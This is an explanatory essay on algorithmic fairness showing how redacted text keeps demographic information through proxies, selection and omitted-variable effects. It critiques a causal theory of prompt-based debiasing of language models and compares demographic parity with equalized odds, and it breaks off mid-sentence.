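# Why text without demographic terms can still depend on demographic attributes, and what debiasing can require instead

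## Demographic terms, proxies and statistical independence

Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals make many decisions about people by reading text such as CVs, loan applications, case files and clinical notes. Often, by law or by the organisation's own rules, these decisions should not depend on a demographic attribute such as gender, race or age. One common safeguard is to redact the text before a person or a computer model reads it. Redaction deletes or neutralises every explicit mention of the attribute, such as a pronoun, a title or a racial label, and usually the name as well. Hobbies, colleges, job histories, dialect and turns of phrase remain in the text.

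Whether redacting words from a text also makes a decision independent of a demographic attribute is a question about probabilities. In the notation used here, A is the attribute, X is the text as the reader receives it, and f(X) is the decision or prediction that the reader, human or machine, makes from it. Y is the true label, the fact being predicted, such as whether an applicant would do the job well. H is a neural network's internal representation, the long list of numbers into which it first converts the text.

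### Three claims that sound alike

"Our screening is blind to gender" can mean at least three things:

- The text contains no explicit mention of A.
- Nobody can predict A from the text any better than without it.
- The decision does not depend on A.

A word list is enough to check a text for explicit demographic terms. Testing whether a demographic attribute A can be predicted from the text, or whether decisions vary with A, requires a group of people whose attribute is recorded outside the text.

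Predictability and dependence can both be defined in terms of statistical independence. Two variables are independent, written X ⊥ A, if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Here, this means that the chance of belonging to a given group is the same whatever the text contains, so P(A = a | X = x) = P(A = a) for every text x and group a. For a yes-or-no decision f(X), *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that f(X) ⊥ A requires the acceptance rate P(f(X) = 1 | A = a) to be the same for every group a. This requirement is known as demographic parity.

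### A netball club on a redacted CV

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job with redacted CVs that do not state their gender. Forty of the women and five of the men list a netball club.

| CV | Women | Men | Chance that the applicant is a woman | Invited to interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a netball club | 40 | 5 | 40/45 = 89% | 20% |
| Does not | 60 | 95 | 60/155 = 39% | 50% |

Half of all applicants are women, so if the phrase were independent of gender, both rows of the fourth column would show 50%. Instead, the probability that an applicant is a woman is 89% with the phrase and 39% without it.

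Now suppose that the employer, for whatever reason, invites 20% of the applicants who list the club and 50% of the others, and that within each row women and men do equally well. Of the 100 women, 8 of the netball players and 30 of the rest get an interview, which makes 38%. Of the 100 men the expected numbers are 1 and 47.5, which makes 48.5%. The gap is 10.5 percentage points, and it factors neatly:

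(50% − 20%) × (40% − 5%) = 10.5%.

Here 30 points is the difference in interview rates between CVs without and with the phrase, and 35 points is the difference in how often women and men list the club. If either difference is zero, so is the gap. Being able to predict gender from a CV therefore makes unequal interview rates possible but not inevitable. For example, an employer who invites 40% of applicants whether or not they mention netball invites 40% of women and 40% of men, even though the phrase still helps predict gender.

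Equal rates can also occur when effects cancel out. Suppose that 5 women and 40 men list a rugby club, nobody lists both sports, and the employer invites only 20% of the rugby players, as it does with the netball players. Then 36.5% of each group get an interview. The decision is independent of gender, yet 40 women still have worse odds because they list netball. The condition f(X) ⊥ A describes the rates of whole groups and doesn't show what counted for or against any one applicant.

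### What an unpredictable attribute guarantees

If A is unpredictable from the text, then no decision made from the text alone can depend on A. X ⊥ A means that women and men submit the same mix of texts, so any rule applied to those texts yields the same mix of decisions for both groups.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, prove a version of this for neural networks. They consider an attribute A with two equally common values and a network that computes its decision only from H. If H is independent of A, so is the decision. They call an attribute "guarded" if no one can train a classifier to predict it from H with better than chance accuracy, and "leaked" if someone can.

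Michael Feldman and colleagues reach the same place from the other end in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), where they show that one can turn any decision with disparate impact into a predictor of the attribute. Disparate impact is the legal term for a formally neutral practice that favours one group in its results. In the netball example the conversion is easy: guess "man" for everyone whom the employer invites and "woman" for everyone else. The guess is wrong for 38% of the women and 51.5% of the men, an average of 44.75%, where coin-tossing would give 50%. The unequal decisions are themselves evidence about gender, so they could not have come from text that held no such evidence. (The disparity here is not trivial by legal standards either. The women's rate is 78% of the men's, just under the four-fifths ratio that often serves as a rule of thumb in American disparate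 impact cases.)

The argument also has a graded form, which is more useful in practice because A is rarely completely unpredictable. With two groups of equal size, the gap in acceptance rates can be at most 2p − 1, where p is the best achievable accuracy at guessing A. The best guess from the netball phrase alone is right for 40 women and 95 men, or 67.5% of applicants, so no decision based only on the phrase can produce a gap of more than 35 points. If the best accuracy were 60%, the maximum gap would be 20 points.

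The guarantee applies only to readers who see nothing but the text, so it doesn't cover a recruiter who also has the applicant's photograph or unredacted email address. It also requires that the attribute be unpredictable from the text by any method, which is a much stronger condition than one person or one weak classifier failing to guess it.

Even if a text never explicitly mentions a demographic attribute, the attribute may still be predictable from the text, and a decision based on the text may still depend on the attribute. The 200 CVs contain no word for gender.

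### Holding something fixed

Within each row of the table, women and men have the same interview rate, which is 20% with the phrase and 50% without it. This is conditional independence, meaning independence among cases that share the value of a third variable. It is written f(X) ⊥ A | X, where the bar reads "given". It holds for any reader who sees only the text and uses nothing else related to A, because two people with identical texts then have the same chance of an interview. Women and men can still have different interview rates overall, because they do not submit identical texts.

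Conditioning on the true label gives f(X) ⊥ A | Y, known as equalized odds, which requires equal rates among people who are equally suited to the job. *Classification* also discusses conditioning on a feature such as educational attainment, but warns against conditioning on the mechanism by which the decision-maker discriminates. Its example is an employer who sets needlessly high educational requirements because one group meets them less often. Comparing only applicants with the same education removes the disparity from the statistics but not from the hiring. Similarly, an analyst who compares netball players only with other netball players will report no gap between women and men, and so miss the 10.5-point difference.

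A causal graph makes it easier to see what a given comparison leaves out. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A simple one for the netball example is

gender → netball club on the CV → interview.

Gender influences which sports people take up, and the sports listed on a CV influence whether the employer offers an interview, so gender and interviews are associated. Holding the listed sports fixed blocks this path. Redacting pronouns and titles removes a second path from gender to interviews but leaves the path through sports.

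A textual feature can indicate a demographic attribute without being caused by it. For example, where a person's parents came from may influence both the person's racial group and the dialect they write in. Dialect and race then share a common cause, so dialect carries information about race even though neither causes the other. How cases are selected for a dataset can also create or hide associations.

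### Proxies, one at a time and in combination

A proxy is any remaining feature of the text that is statistically associated with the attribute, such as the netball club. The more often a feature appears in one group relative to the other, the stronger a proxy it is. Women list the club eight times as often as men (40% against 5%), so finding it on a CV raises the odds that the applicant is a woman from even to 8 to 1, which is the 89% in the table.

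Few phrases are that informative, but many weak ones together can be. Suppose a phrase is 1.2 times as common among women as among men. One such phrase on a CV raises the probability that the writer is a woman from 50% to about 55%. Ten such phrases, if they occur independently of one another within each gender, multiply the odds by about 6.2 (1.2 to the tenth power) and raise the probability to 86%. *Classification* gives a similar example from web browsing. When it was written, visits to pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States, too small to classify anyone by, but a full browsing history contains many such correlations and supports a much better guess.

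Judging proxies one at a time therefore makes little sense. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures their joint strength as the AUC of a classifier trained to predict the attribute from all the other features. In the netball example, this is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. Useless features would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The netball phrase alone gives 0.675.

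The calculation with ten phrases assumed that each adds new information, but real features overlap, so it is less certain how much they reveal together. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested this on the health records of about 5.2 million American patients. They first predicted race and ethnicity from statistics on names and home areas, then added more than 1,000 other features, including diagnoses, procedures, insurance and vital signs. This raised their main accuracy measure, on which 1 is perfect, only from 0.933 to 0.944. Models that used only the other features never did as well as those that used only names and home areas, and they left considerable uncertainty about race.

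That is good evidence against the idea that any sufficiently large file reveals race with near certainty. It is weaker evidence for redaction, because the records were coded rather than free text, and because text can leave an attribute uncertain without being independent of it. In the netball example, anyone guessing gender from the phrase is wrong about a third of the time, yet women still get fewer interviews.

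### Fairness through unawareness

In computer science, the idea that leaving a demographic attribute out of the inputs can prevent discrimination is called "fairness through unawareness". Its formal definition is very easy to satisfy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that any function satisfies it as long as the attribute is not one of the inputs, whatever the other inputs are. Redacting demographic terms applies the same idea to text.

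*Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008), an early paper in the field, studied the if-then rules that software extracts from databases for uses such as credit approval. It showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. For example, a rule that denies credit in a certain district looks harmless until someone combines it with census data on who lives there. The paper gave a precise formulation of this problem, known as redlining, the practice of withholding financial services from particular neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour.

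*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) treats redlining as one case of redundant encoding, in which the data contain an attribute a second time in another form. The paper considers advertising based on months or years of online activity, where group membership may be encoded "holographically", across the whole history rather than in any single entry. It argues that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had found that his male friends' stated preferences could be used to predict it. It adds that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody knows they exist. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) likewise states that unawareness, which means ignoring protected attributes, is ineffective because of redundant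 encodings.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes a tension between two theories of American antidiscrimination law: anticlassification, which objects to sorting people by race or sex at all, and antisubordination, which objects to keeping disadvantaged groups down. If a model reconstructs a demographic attribute from proxies and uses it, redacting the explicit terms addresses the anticlassification objection only formally.

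Leaving out a demographic attribute can still narrow the gap between groups, so it is too strong to call the practice ineffective in general. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained pairs of models with and without the attribute on American census data and Swiss employment records. Leaving it out reduced the gap by roughly 15 to 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. In one test, they imitated an Austrian system that denies costly job training to people with the poorest employment prospects. With gender among the inputs, a model based on decision trees put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in this group. Without gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, which reduced the gap from 4.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

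Those were tables with a modest number of columns. *Classification* predicts a worse result for large feature spaces, where a model without the attribute will find a substitute among the other features and end up essentially equivalent to the original. Text is a large feature space, and Elazar and Goldberg cite many studies that predict age, race and gender from it. Redaction will probably achieve less on a CV than column deletion does on a table, but how much less has to be measured.

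Unawareness also concerns only what the decision-maker sees. The figures of 38% and 48.5% could be calculated only because someone had recorded who was a woman. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deliberate omission of the attribute from cases where the information is missing or legally unavailable. An organisation that never collects the attribute can still redact text, but will struggle to find out whether the redaction worked.

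Deleting the proxies as well would mean identifying them all, which is practically impossible in high-dimensional data, according to the Alan Turing Institute's guide for practitioners, *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*. Even with a complete list, someone would have to decide which to remove. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, observes that accurate decisions will often mean considering factors correlated with a protected attribute, and that there is no obvious way to decide how much correlation is too much, or how relevant a factor must be to justify keeping it. An employer can do without the netball club, but for some jobs it has good reason to consider years of uninterrupted work experience, which may also differ between women and men.

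## Theory: how neutral text stays tied to the attribute

### Where the weight of a deleted attribute goes

Suppose interviewers once scored the 200 applicants in the netball example, taking one point off every woman and ignoring netball. The employer now wants to reproduce those scores with linear regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum of features. If gender is among the features, the fitted weights match the interviewers' rule exactly, with −1 for being a woman and 0 for the netball phrase. If the employer deletes gender and fits the regression to the phrase alone, its weight becomes about −0.50.

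That figure follows from the table of CVs. Women make up 88.9% of the applicants who list the club and 38.7% of the others, so the two groups lost an average of 0.889 and 0.387 points. A regression on one yes-or-no feature reproduces the two averages, so its weight is the difference between them, −(0.889 − 0.387) = −0.50.

A short note called *omitted variable bias* (2015) derives the general formula, with wages, education and race as its example. Let the past scores equal b₀ + b₁x + b₂A plus random noise, where x is a feature that stays in the data. Without A, the weight of x becomes

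b₁ + b₂ × Cov(x, A) / Var(x).

The covariance Cov(x, A) measures how much x and A vary together, and the variance Var(x) measures how much x varies. For two yes-or-no variables, the ratio of the covariance to the variance is the difference in proportions, here 0.889 − 0.387. Collecting more data does not shrink the extra term, which is zero only if A had no effect on the scores (b₂ = 0) or x and A are uncorrelated.

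Deleting A increases discrimination against some people but reduces it for the group as a whole, so the note's conclusion that deletion is likely to amplify discrimination is only partly right. The new model deducts 0.50 points for listing the club, which 40% of the women and 5% of the men do. Women therefore score 0.50 × 35% = 0.18 points below men on average, whereas the interviewers scored them a full point below. This is in line with the narrower gaps that Höltgen and Oliver measured. When past scores depended only on gender, the share of the penalty that survives deletion equals the share of the variance in gender that the remaining features explain, which is about 18% for the phrase alone. Richer text explains more of that variance, so the surviving share rises towards 100%. The people who do worse than before are those who have the proxy but don't belong to the group. Five men who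 play netball now score half a point below the men who don't, although the interviewers never marked them down.

The note's remedy is to train the model with A included and then drop the term for A, or replace it with a constant. In the example, every applicant then gets the same score. The employer has to know the applicants' gender to train the model, but not to use the model afterwards. The remedy undoes only the weight shift. If playing netball really did add half a point to an applicant's score, women would still score 0.18 points higher on average, so the scores would still depend on gender.

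Comparing the two regressions can also test for proxies. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, describes auditors fitting a model with and without the attribute and checking whether a feature's weight shrinks when the attribute is included. The netball phrase's weight goes from −0.50 to 0, so the phrase was standing in for gender. The test becomes unreliable when features overlap. If two features always take the same value, ridge regression (a variant that penalises large weights) gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are included, but gives either one a weight of 1 when it is included alone. An auditor would conclude that whichever feature was in the model first was a proxy for the other, and Tschantz points out that only knowledge of the subject can settle which is the proxy. Words in a text overlap a great deal, so text will usually have this problem.

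A feature can be nearly useless for predicting gender overall and still get a large weight. Suppose that two of the women name a women's college and none of the men do. A classifier using only this feature would reach an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance, but a regression on the feature alone would give it a weight of −0.51, about the same as netball, because everyone who names the college is a woman. For this reason, Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper from the lending industry, argues that a test should look at a feature's most revealing value rather than an average over all its values, since a complex model can single out that value. The threshold also has to allow for the size of the group. A rule that flags a feature once 95% of the people who share some value belong to the group requires evidence of 19 to 1 for a group that makes up half the population, and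 about 614 to 1 for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence and calculates a separate percentage for each group.

### Strong proxies and biased labels

The weight shift needs both a proxy and a difference in the labels for the proxy to pick up. Ceccon and colleagues varied the labels in five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. They left the demographic attribute out of the inputs, changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, and tested the models on unaltered labels. Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates, meaning how much more often the model correctly identifies positive cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. Equalized odds requires this gap to be zero.

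| Task and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Local crime rate, ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, gender | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
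| Credit risk, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The X-rays are the clearest case. A network can predict a patient's gender from the image almost perfectly. This did no visible harm with the original labels, but when every positive label for women was changed to negative, the gap rose to 0.48. In the employment data, where the remaining features are much less predictive of race, the same treatment moved the gap by an amount that could be chance. Because that model could not accurately distinguish the group whose labels had changed, it became worse at recognising true positives in both groups. The researchers also removed the strongest proxies from the data on income and gender one at a time, and each removal weakened the effect of the changed labels.

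Proxies can be harmful even when nobody tampers with the labels. Two rows start with gaps above 0.3. In the income data, 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people have a high income. In the crime data, 73% of the communities in the advantaged group and 18% of the others have a low crime rate. In the X-ray data, men and women have almost the same rate of disease (41% and 40%). The formula for the weight shift does not require b₂ to come from prejudice. Any difference between groups that the other features do not account for will put weight on the proxies, whether it comes from biased interviewers, unequal circumstances or a real difference in the outcome.

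### Selection: how a dataset creates associations

The associations described so far come from people's lives; for example, more women than men play netball. A dataset can add others. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) bases its causal account of biased decisions by large language models on this possibility. It uses demographic parity as the standard for an unbiased decision.

Their introductory example is a hospital that admits only people with at least one of two symptoms. Each symptom comes from a different disease, and the two diseases are unrelated in the general population. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 10 have both gallstones and asthma, 90 have only gallstones, 90 have only asthma and 810 have neither. Asthma affects 10% of people with gallstones and 10% of people without, so the two are independent. If everyone with a disease has its symptom and nobody else does,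 the hospital admits 190 people. Only 10 of its 100 patients with gallstones have asthma, but all 90 of its patients without gallstones do, because the hospital admits nobody who has neither disease. A doctor who saw only these patients might think that gallstones protect against asthma.

This is Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946. In a causal graph, the arrows from the two symptoms meet at admission:

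gallstones → pain → admission ← wheezing ← asthma.

A node where two arrows meet like this is a collider. It normally blocks the path it sits on, so knowing whether someone has gallstones doesn't help predict whether they have asthma. Looking only at cases with one value of the collider, such as admitted patients, opens the path.

Li and colleagues explain occupational stereotypes in text in the same way. They imagine an ideal corpus free of historical discrimination and treat the real corpus as a skewed selection from it. Suppose the ideal corpus has 100 sentences each about male CEOs, female CEOs, male secretaries and female secretaries. If the real corpus contains 90 of the sentences about male CEOs and 90 of those about female secretaries, but only 10 from each of the other two groups, then 90% of its sentences about secretaries are about women.

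They even claim that the stereotype does not come from a direct causal relation or a common cause linking gender and occupation. This is hard to accept as a general claim. Schooling, parental leave and discrimination by employers all affect who becomes a secretary, so a corpus that described every worker accurately would also show an association. This matters less for the rest of their argument than one might expect, because sentences about secretaries are mostly about women, whatever the cause of the association.

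Selection can also hide an association. Suppose we keep all the skewed corpus's sentences about female CEOs and male secretaries, but only one in nine of those about male CEOs and female secretaries. Ten of each kind remain, and occupation no longer predicts gender. Li and colleagues note that a suitable selection can even make a disease and the symptom it causes look independent. They hope to debias a language model with a prompt that makes this kind of correction.

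### How a sentence that names no group inherits one

Their graph of the training text connects these parts:

- **Social category**: the attribute A, for instance gender.
- **Entity**: a participant, such as a driver, a patient or a secretary.
- **Scenario**: the situation, such as hiring or medical care.
- **Selection, S**: whether a text gets into the corpus, which depends on the social category, the entity and the scenario together. Every text in the corpus has S = 1.
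- **Social-agnostic fact**: text with no explicit mention of the social category. Its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, are the entity and the scenario.
- **Social-salient text**: text with an explicit mention. Its parents are the social category and the social-agnostic fact.

There is also a node for text that follows from the facts, such as the answer to a question about them.

A redacted CV is a social-agnostic fact in this vocabulary. No arrow leads to it from the social category, and yet it can depend on the category, because S is a collider and everything in the corpus has S = 1. That opens the path

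social category → S ← entity → social-agnostic fact.

In the skewed corpus, a sentence saying that the secretary asked for a pay rise contains no gendered words, but nine times out of ten it is about a woman. Redaction turns social-salient text into a social-agnostic fact without changing the association between the social category and the entities and scenarios that the fact describes.

The graph arguably understates the problem because it has no arrow directly from the social category to the social-agnostic fact, and so no obvious way to represent differences in how people write. Two nurses applying for the same job share an entity and a scenario, but their dialect or phrasing may still differ by group. Adding the arrow would give redacted text a second link to A, which would remain even if every occupation and situation were perfectly balanced.

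### Three conditions and the prompts meant to meet them

A second graph describes a trained model making a decision. It replaces the entity, the scenario, the social category and the two kinds of text with the model's internal representations of them, which are parts of H. The decision has two parents, the social-agnostic fact and the social-salient text. Information about A can therefore reach the decision through the explicit mention in the social-salient text, or from the entity and the scenario through the social-agnostic fact.

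The new node, "prompt properly considered" (PPC), is a second selection variable attached to all five representations. The user's prompt sets its value. Li and colleagues want a prompt to act on the model's associations in the same way that the one-in-nine rule acted on the skewed corpus.

The running example is a sentence in which a driver offers a ride to a teacher, "but she had an accident on the way". "She" sensibly refers to the driver, who is the one driving, but a model that has mostly seen male drivers and female teachers may pick the teacher. There are three conditions, each with its own prompting strategy, and all are meant to hold given S = 1 and PPC = 1.

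| Condition | Prompt for the driver sentence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (1) A ⊥ social-agnostic fact | State that the driver having the accident is more likely in real life than the teacher having it, then ask about "she" | The path from A through the social-salient text to the decision |
| (2) A ⊥ entity, and A ⊥ scenario | "Assume male and female are equally represented in drivers and in teachers" | The path through the social-salient text, and the arrows leading out of the fact, which the condition does not constrain directly |
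| (3) A ⊥ social-salient text | "Do not answer the question using gender information" | The path from A through entity and scenario to the fact, and from there to the decision |

The prompt for condition (1) gives the model world knowledge unrelated to gender but leaves the word "she" in place. The prompt for condition (2) contradicts the stereotype, but the model can still use the pronoun as a shortcut. The prompt for condition (3) tells the model to disregard the pronoun but leaves its skewed assumptions about drivers and teachers unchanged. Li and colleagues say that none of the strategies is enough alone and recommend combining them, which reduced stereotyped answers in their experiments.

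Theorem 3.1 states what the combination achieves in principle. If conditions (1), (2) and (3) hold together, then

f(X) ⊥ A | S = 1, PPC = 1.

The decision has two direct parents, so given S = 1 and PPC = 1, it is independent of A if both parents are. Condition (1) directly makes the social-agnostic fact independent of A, and condition (2) does so indirectly, through the fact's own parents. Condition (3) makes the social-salient text independent of A, so the decision is too.

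### A gap in the proof

The proof assumes that if two variables are each independent of A, anything computed from both is also independent of A. This is false in general, as an example with two coins shows.

Let A and P1 be independent fair coins with the values 0 and 1. Let P2 be A XOR P1, which is 1 if A and P1 differ and 0 if they are the same. Let the decision be P1 XOR P2. There are four equally likely cases:

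| A | P1 | P2 = A XOR P1 | Decision = P1 XOR P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

P1 is 1 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, and so is P2. Neither one alone helps predict A, but the decision equals A in every row.

Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, trace examples of this pattern back to Bernstein in 1927. Li and colleagues do not consider it, but it fits their graph. Let P1 be the social-agnostic fact and P2 the social-salient text, whose parents in the graph are the social category and the fact. Let the entity also equal P1, let the scenario be the same in every case, and let both selections admit everything. Conditions (1), (2) and (3) then all hold, but A can still be recovered exactly from the decision, so Theorem 3.1 is false as stated.

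The remark that condition (2) indirectly secures the independence of the fact contains the same mistake. An entity and a scenario can each be independent of A while their combination is not. If women and men are equally often surgeons and equally often on night shift, but the female surgeons mostly work days and the male surgeons mostly work nights, then a text that mentions a surgeon on night shift probably describes a man. Condition (2) therefore does not imply condition (1), and the proof needs (1), although Li and colleagues write that the two conditions may look redundant from a purely technical standpoint.

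Redaction itself can produce documents that reveal a person's gender only when read together. Suppose a family court replaces the names of a mother and a father with Person X and Person Y, tossing a coin to decide who gets which label, and that half of the applicants for custody are women. In one document, the applicant is identified as Person X. In another, Person Y is described as having given birth to the child. Because the labels were assigned at random, neither document alone provides any information about the applicant's gender, but a reader who has both can work out that the applicant is the father.

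The repair is to require joint independence, which means that A is independent of the pair:

A ⊥ (social-agnostic fact, social-salient text) | S = 1, PPC = 1.

Let u be a value of the fact and v a value of the salient text. Within the selected cases, the probability of a positive decision for group a is the sum, over all pairs (u, v), of P(f(X) = 1 | u, v) × P(u, v | A = a). The first factor does not depend on A, because A affects the decision only through the decision's parents. The second does not depend on A either, because the fact and the salient text are jointly independent of A. The sum is therefore the same for every group, which proves the theorem.

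Joint independence also follows if A is independent of the fact and, among cases with the same fact, independent of the salient text. The custody file fails the second requirement because the other document determines A once the reader knows that the applicant is Person X. So a classifier that looks for A must be given all the parts together. This is also why Elazar and Goldberg's guarantee, which concerns the whole of H, is sound, but a guarantee for each part of H would not be.

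Li and colleagues cannot defend this step of their proof by assuming faithfulness, the principle that every independence in the data reflects a separation in the causal graph, because their method relies on violating it. Many methods for inferring causal graphs from data assume faithfulness, and with it the proof would work. As Marx and colleagues define separation, one set of nodes is separated from another if every single pair is, so separations between pairs combine as the proof needs. But the graph has an arrow from the social category to the social-salient text, so nothing can separate the two, and condition (3) can hold only as an independence that the graph does not entail. Li and colleagues themselves say that independences created by selection are violations of faithfulness.

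A better defence is that exact violations are rare. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, report the standard result that they have measure zero, which means roughly that a system with randomly chosen probabilities would almost never contain one. But people who debias a system adjust a prompt or a model until an association disappears, so they aim for the cases that random probabilities would almost never produce. The court's coin toss also creates a violation by design.

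Near-violations are also common in small samples, according to Lee and colleagues, and the problem grows with the number of parts. In one of their examples, three coins together determine an outcome with 90% reliability, although no single coin or pair of coins gives any information about it. In another, they tried to identify the variables that an outcome depended on, using 100 cases. A standard method, which tests candidate variables one at a time, found 28% of them. Their own method, which can take two further variables into account at each step, found them all. With 1,000 cases, both methods found them all. An auditor who tests a representation part by part on a small sample could easily miss a dependence that a model trained on far more data can use.

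When nobody has recorded the attribute A, organisations often predict it with a classifier and test whether decisions are independent of the prediction. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that passing this test does not guarantee that decisions are independent of the true attribute, even if the prediction is the best possible.

The netball example shows how this can happen. The best guess is "woman" for the 45 applicants who list the club and "man" for the other 155. Suppose that 62 of those 155 mention military service, 47 men and 15 women. That leaves 48 men and 45 women who mention neither, so "man" is still the best guess for both groups. The employer interviews a random 40% of the netball players and all 62 applicants with military service, who are 40% of the 155. The interview rate is then 40% for both guessed genders, but 31% for actual women and 49% for actual men.

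### Can a prompt act as a selection?

Even the repaired theorem applies only if its conditions hold, and whether a prompt can make them hold depends on the claim that the prompt works as a selection variable. Li and colleagues argue that the prompt changes PPC and that the model then conditions on PPC. They reach this view by ruling out two alternatives. They argue that the prompt does not cause changes in the model's representations, because the model's knowledge exists before the prompt is written, and that it is not an intervention, because no user can set an internal node to a chosen value.

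The first of these arguments is true of the model's weights, which a prompt doesn't change. It is much less convincing for H, because the model computes H anew from its whole input, including the prompt. Adding a sentence to the input changes H, so it seems natural to say that the sentence causes the change. Selection may still be a useful way to picture the result. A language model learns to continue text, and an opening that stipulates equal numbers of men and women makes some of its learnt patterns more relevant than others, somewhat as keeping only certain documents would.

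This picture fails as an account of condition (3) because selection cannot add combinations that are missing from the original material. If "she" always refers to a woman in the original material, the same is true in every selection from that material. The text can then be independent of gender only if the selection contains no men or no "she", which leaves nothing to compare. So as long as the representation preserves the pronoun, no selection can meet condition (3) in a group that contains both women and men.

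The instruction not to use gender information makes more sense as a request to change how the model decides, by removing the arrow from the social-salient text to the decision. If the model followed the instruction fully, the social-agnostic fact would be the decision's only parent. Condition (1) would then be enough, and the XOR problem would not arise.

Condition (2) fits the idea of selection, but the correction must have exactly the right strength. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) works this out for a simple linear case. If one variable affects a second with strength α, and the second affects a third with strength β, then a direct effect of −αβ from the first to the third makes those two independent. Any other value leaves an association. A prompt stating that men and women are equally represented contains no information about the strength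 of the model's existing bias, so it may correct too little or too much.

The right strength also differs between populations. The one-in-nine rule balanced the skewed corpus. Applied to the ideal corpus, which has 100 sentences of each kind, the same rule would keep about 11 female secretaries and all 100 male ones, so about 90% of the remaining secretaries would be men. The theorem's conclusion is conditional on S = 1, so it applies only to material selected the way the training text was. An employer's applicants are selected differently, so independence in the training text does not guarantee independence among them, just as the hospital's figures do not describe the town.

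The other assumption is that the model always conditions on PPC. Li and colleagues expect this of a "well-trained and well-aligned" model, but concede that full success may be hard to achieve in practice. They also define PPC = 1 as the situation in which all three strategies have fully achieved their aims. This makes the assumption very strong, because saying that a model has properly considered the prompt already means saying that the conditions hold. Users cannot check this either, since the internal nodes cannot be observed.

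Occasional failures to follow the prompt would matter. Suppose a model follows the prompt in 90% of cases, and in those cases approves 50% of women and 50% of men. In the remaining 10%, it approves 20% of women and 50% of men. Overall, it approves 47% of women and 50% of men, a modest gap.

The problem could be worse if the lapses depend on the text. Suppose the model approves 50% of applicants when it follows the prompt and 20% when it doesn't, for women and men alike. If it fails to follow the prompt in 30% of the women's cases and 10% of the men's, perhaps because their CVs differ in length or style, it approves 41% of the women and 47% of the men. This gap arises even though the decision is independent of gender given PPC = 1, as the theorem states.

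## Theory: which independence to require

Li and colleagues designed their three conditions to ensure demographic parity, f(X) ⊥ A. The main alternative is equalized odds, f(X) ⊥ A | Y. Either could be what people mean when they say a decision does not depend on a demographic attribute, but no useful predictor can satisfy both when groups differ in Y.

### Demographic parity against equalized odds

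Suppose an employer can hire 100 of 200 applicants, who are split evenly between two groups. In group 1, 60 applicants are qualified, and in group 2, 40 are.

| | Take exactly the qualified | Take the best 50 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, group 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Selected, group 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Selected among the qualified, group 1 | 100% | 83% (50 of 60) |
| Selected among the qualified, group 2 | 100% | 100% (40 of 40) |
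| Selected among the unqualified, group 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Selected among the unqualified, group 2 | 0% | 17% (10 of 60) |

Hiring exactly the qualified people satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. Hiring 50 people from each group does the reverse, and requires turning away 10 qualified people from group 1 and hiring 10 unqualified people from group 2.

Imperfect predictors run into the same conflict. A predictor that selects 80% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified in both groups meets equalized odds. It selects 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, and the gap again factors:

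(80% − 30%) × (60% − 40%) = 10%.

The groups differ in how many people are qualified, so the gap is zero only if the predictor selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

The choice between the two requirements depends partly on how far the labels can be trusted. Suppose that 60 people in each group are qualified, but past interviewers recorded only 40 of those in group 2 as qualified. A predictor that reproduces those records exactly meets equalized odds but rejects 20 qualified people in group 2. Because demographic parity does not use the label Y, labeling errors do not affect it, but it also ignores real differences between the groups.

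### Counterfactual invariance

A different approach is to begin with individuals and ask which group-level condition follows. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(a) for the text that would have existed had the attribute been a, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to A if

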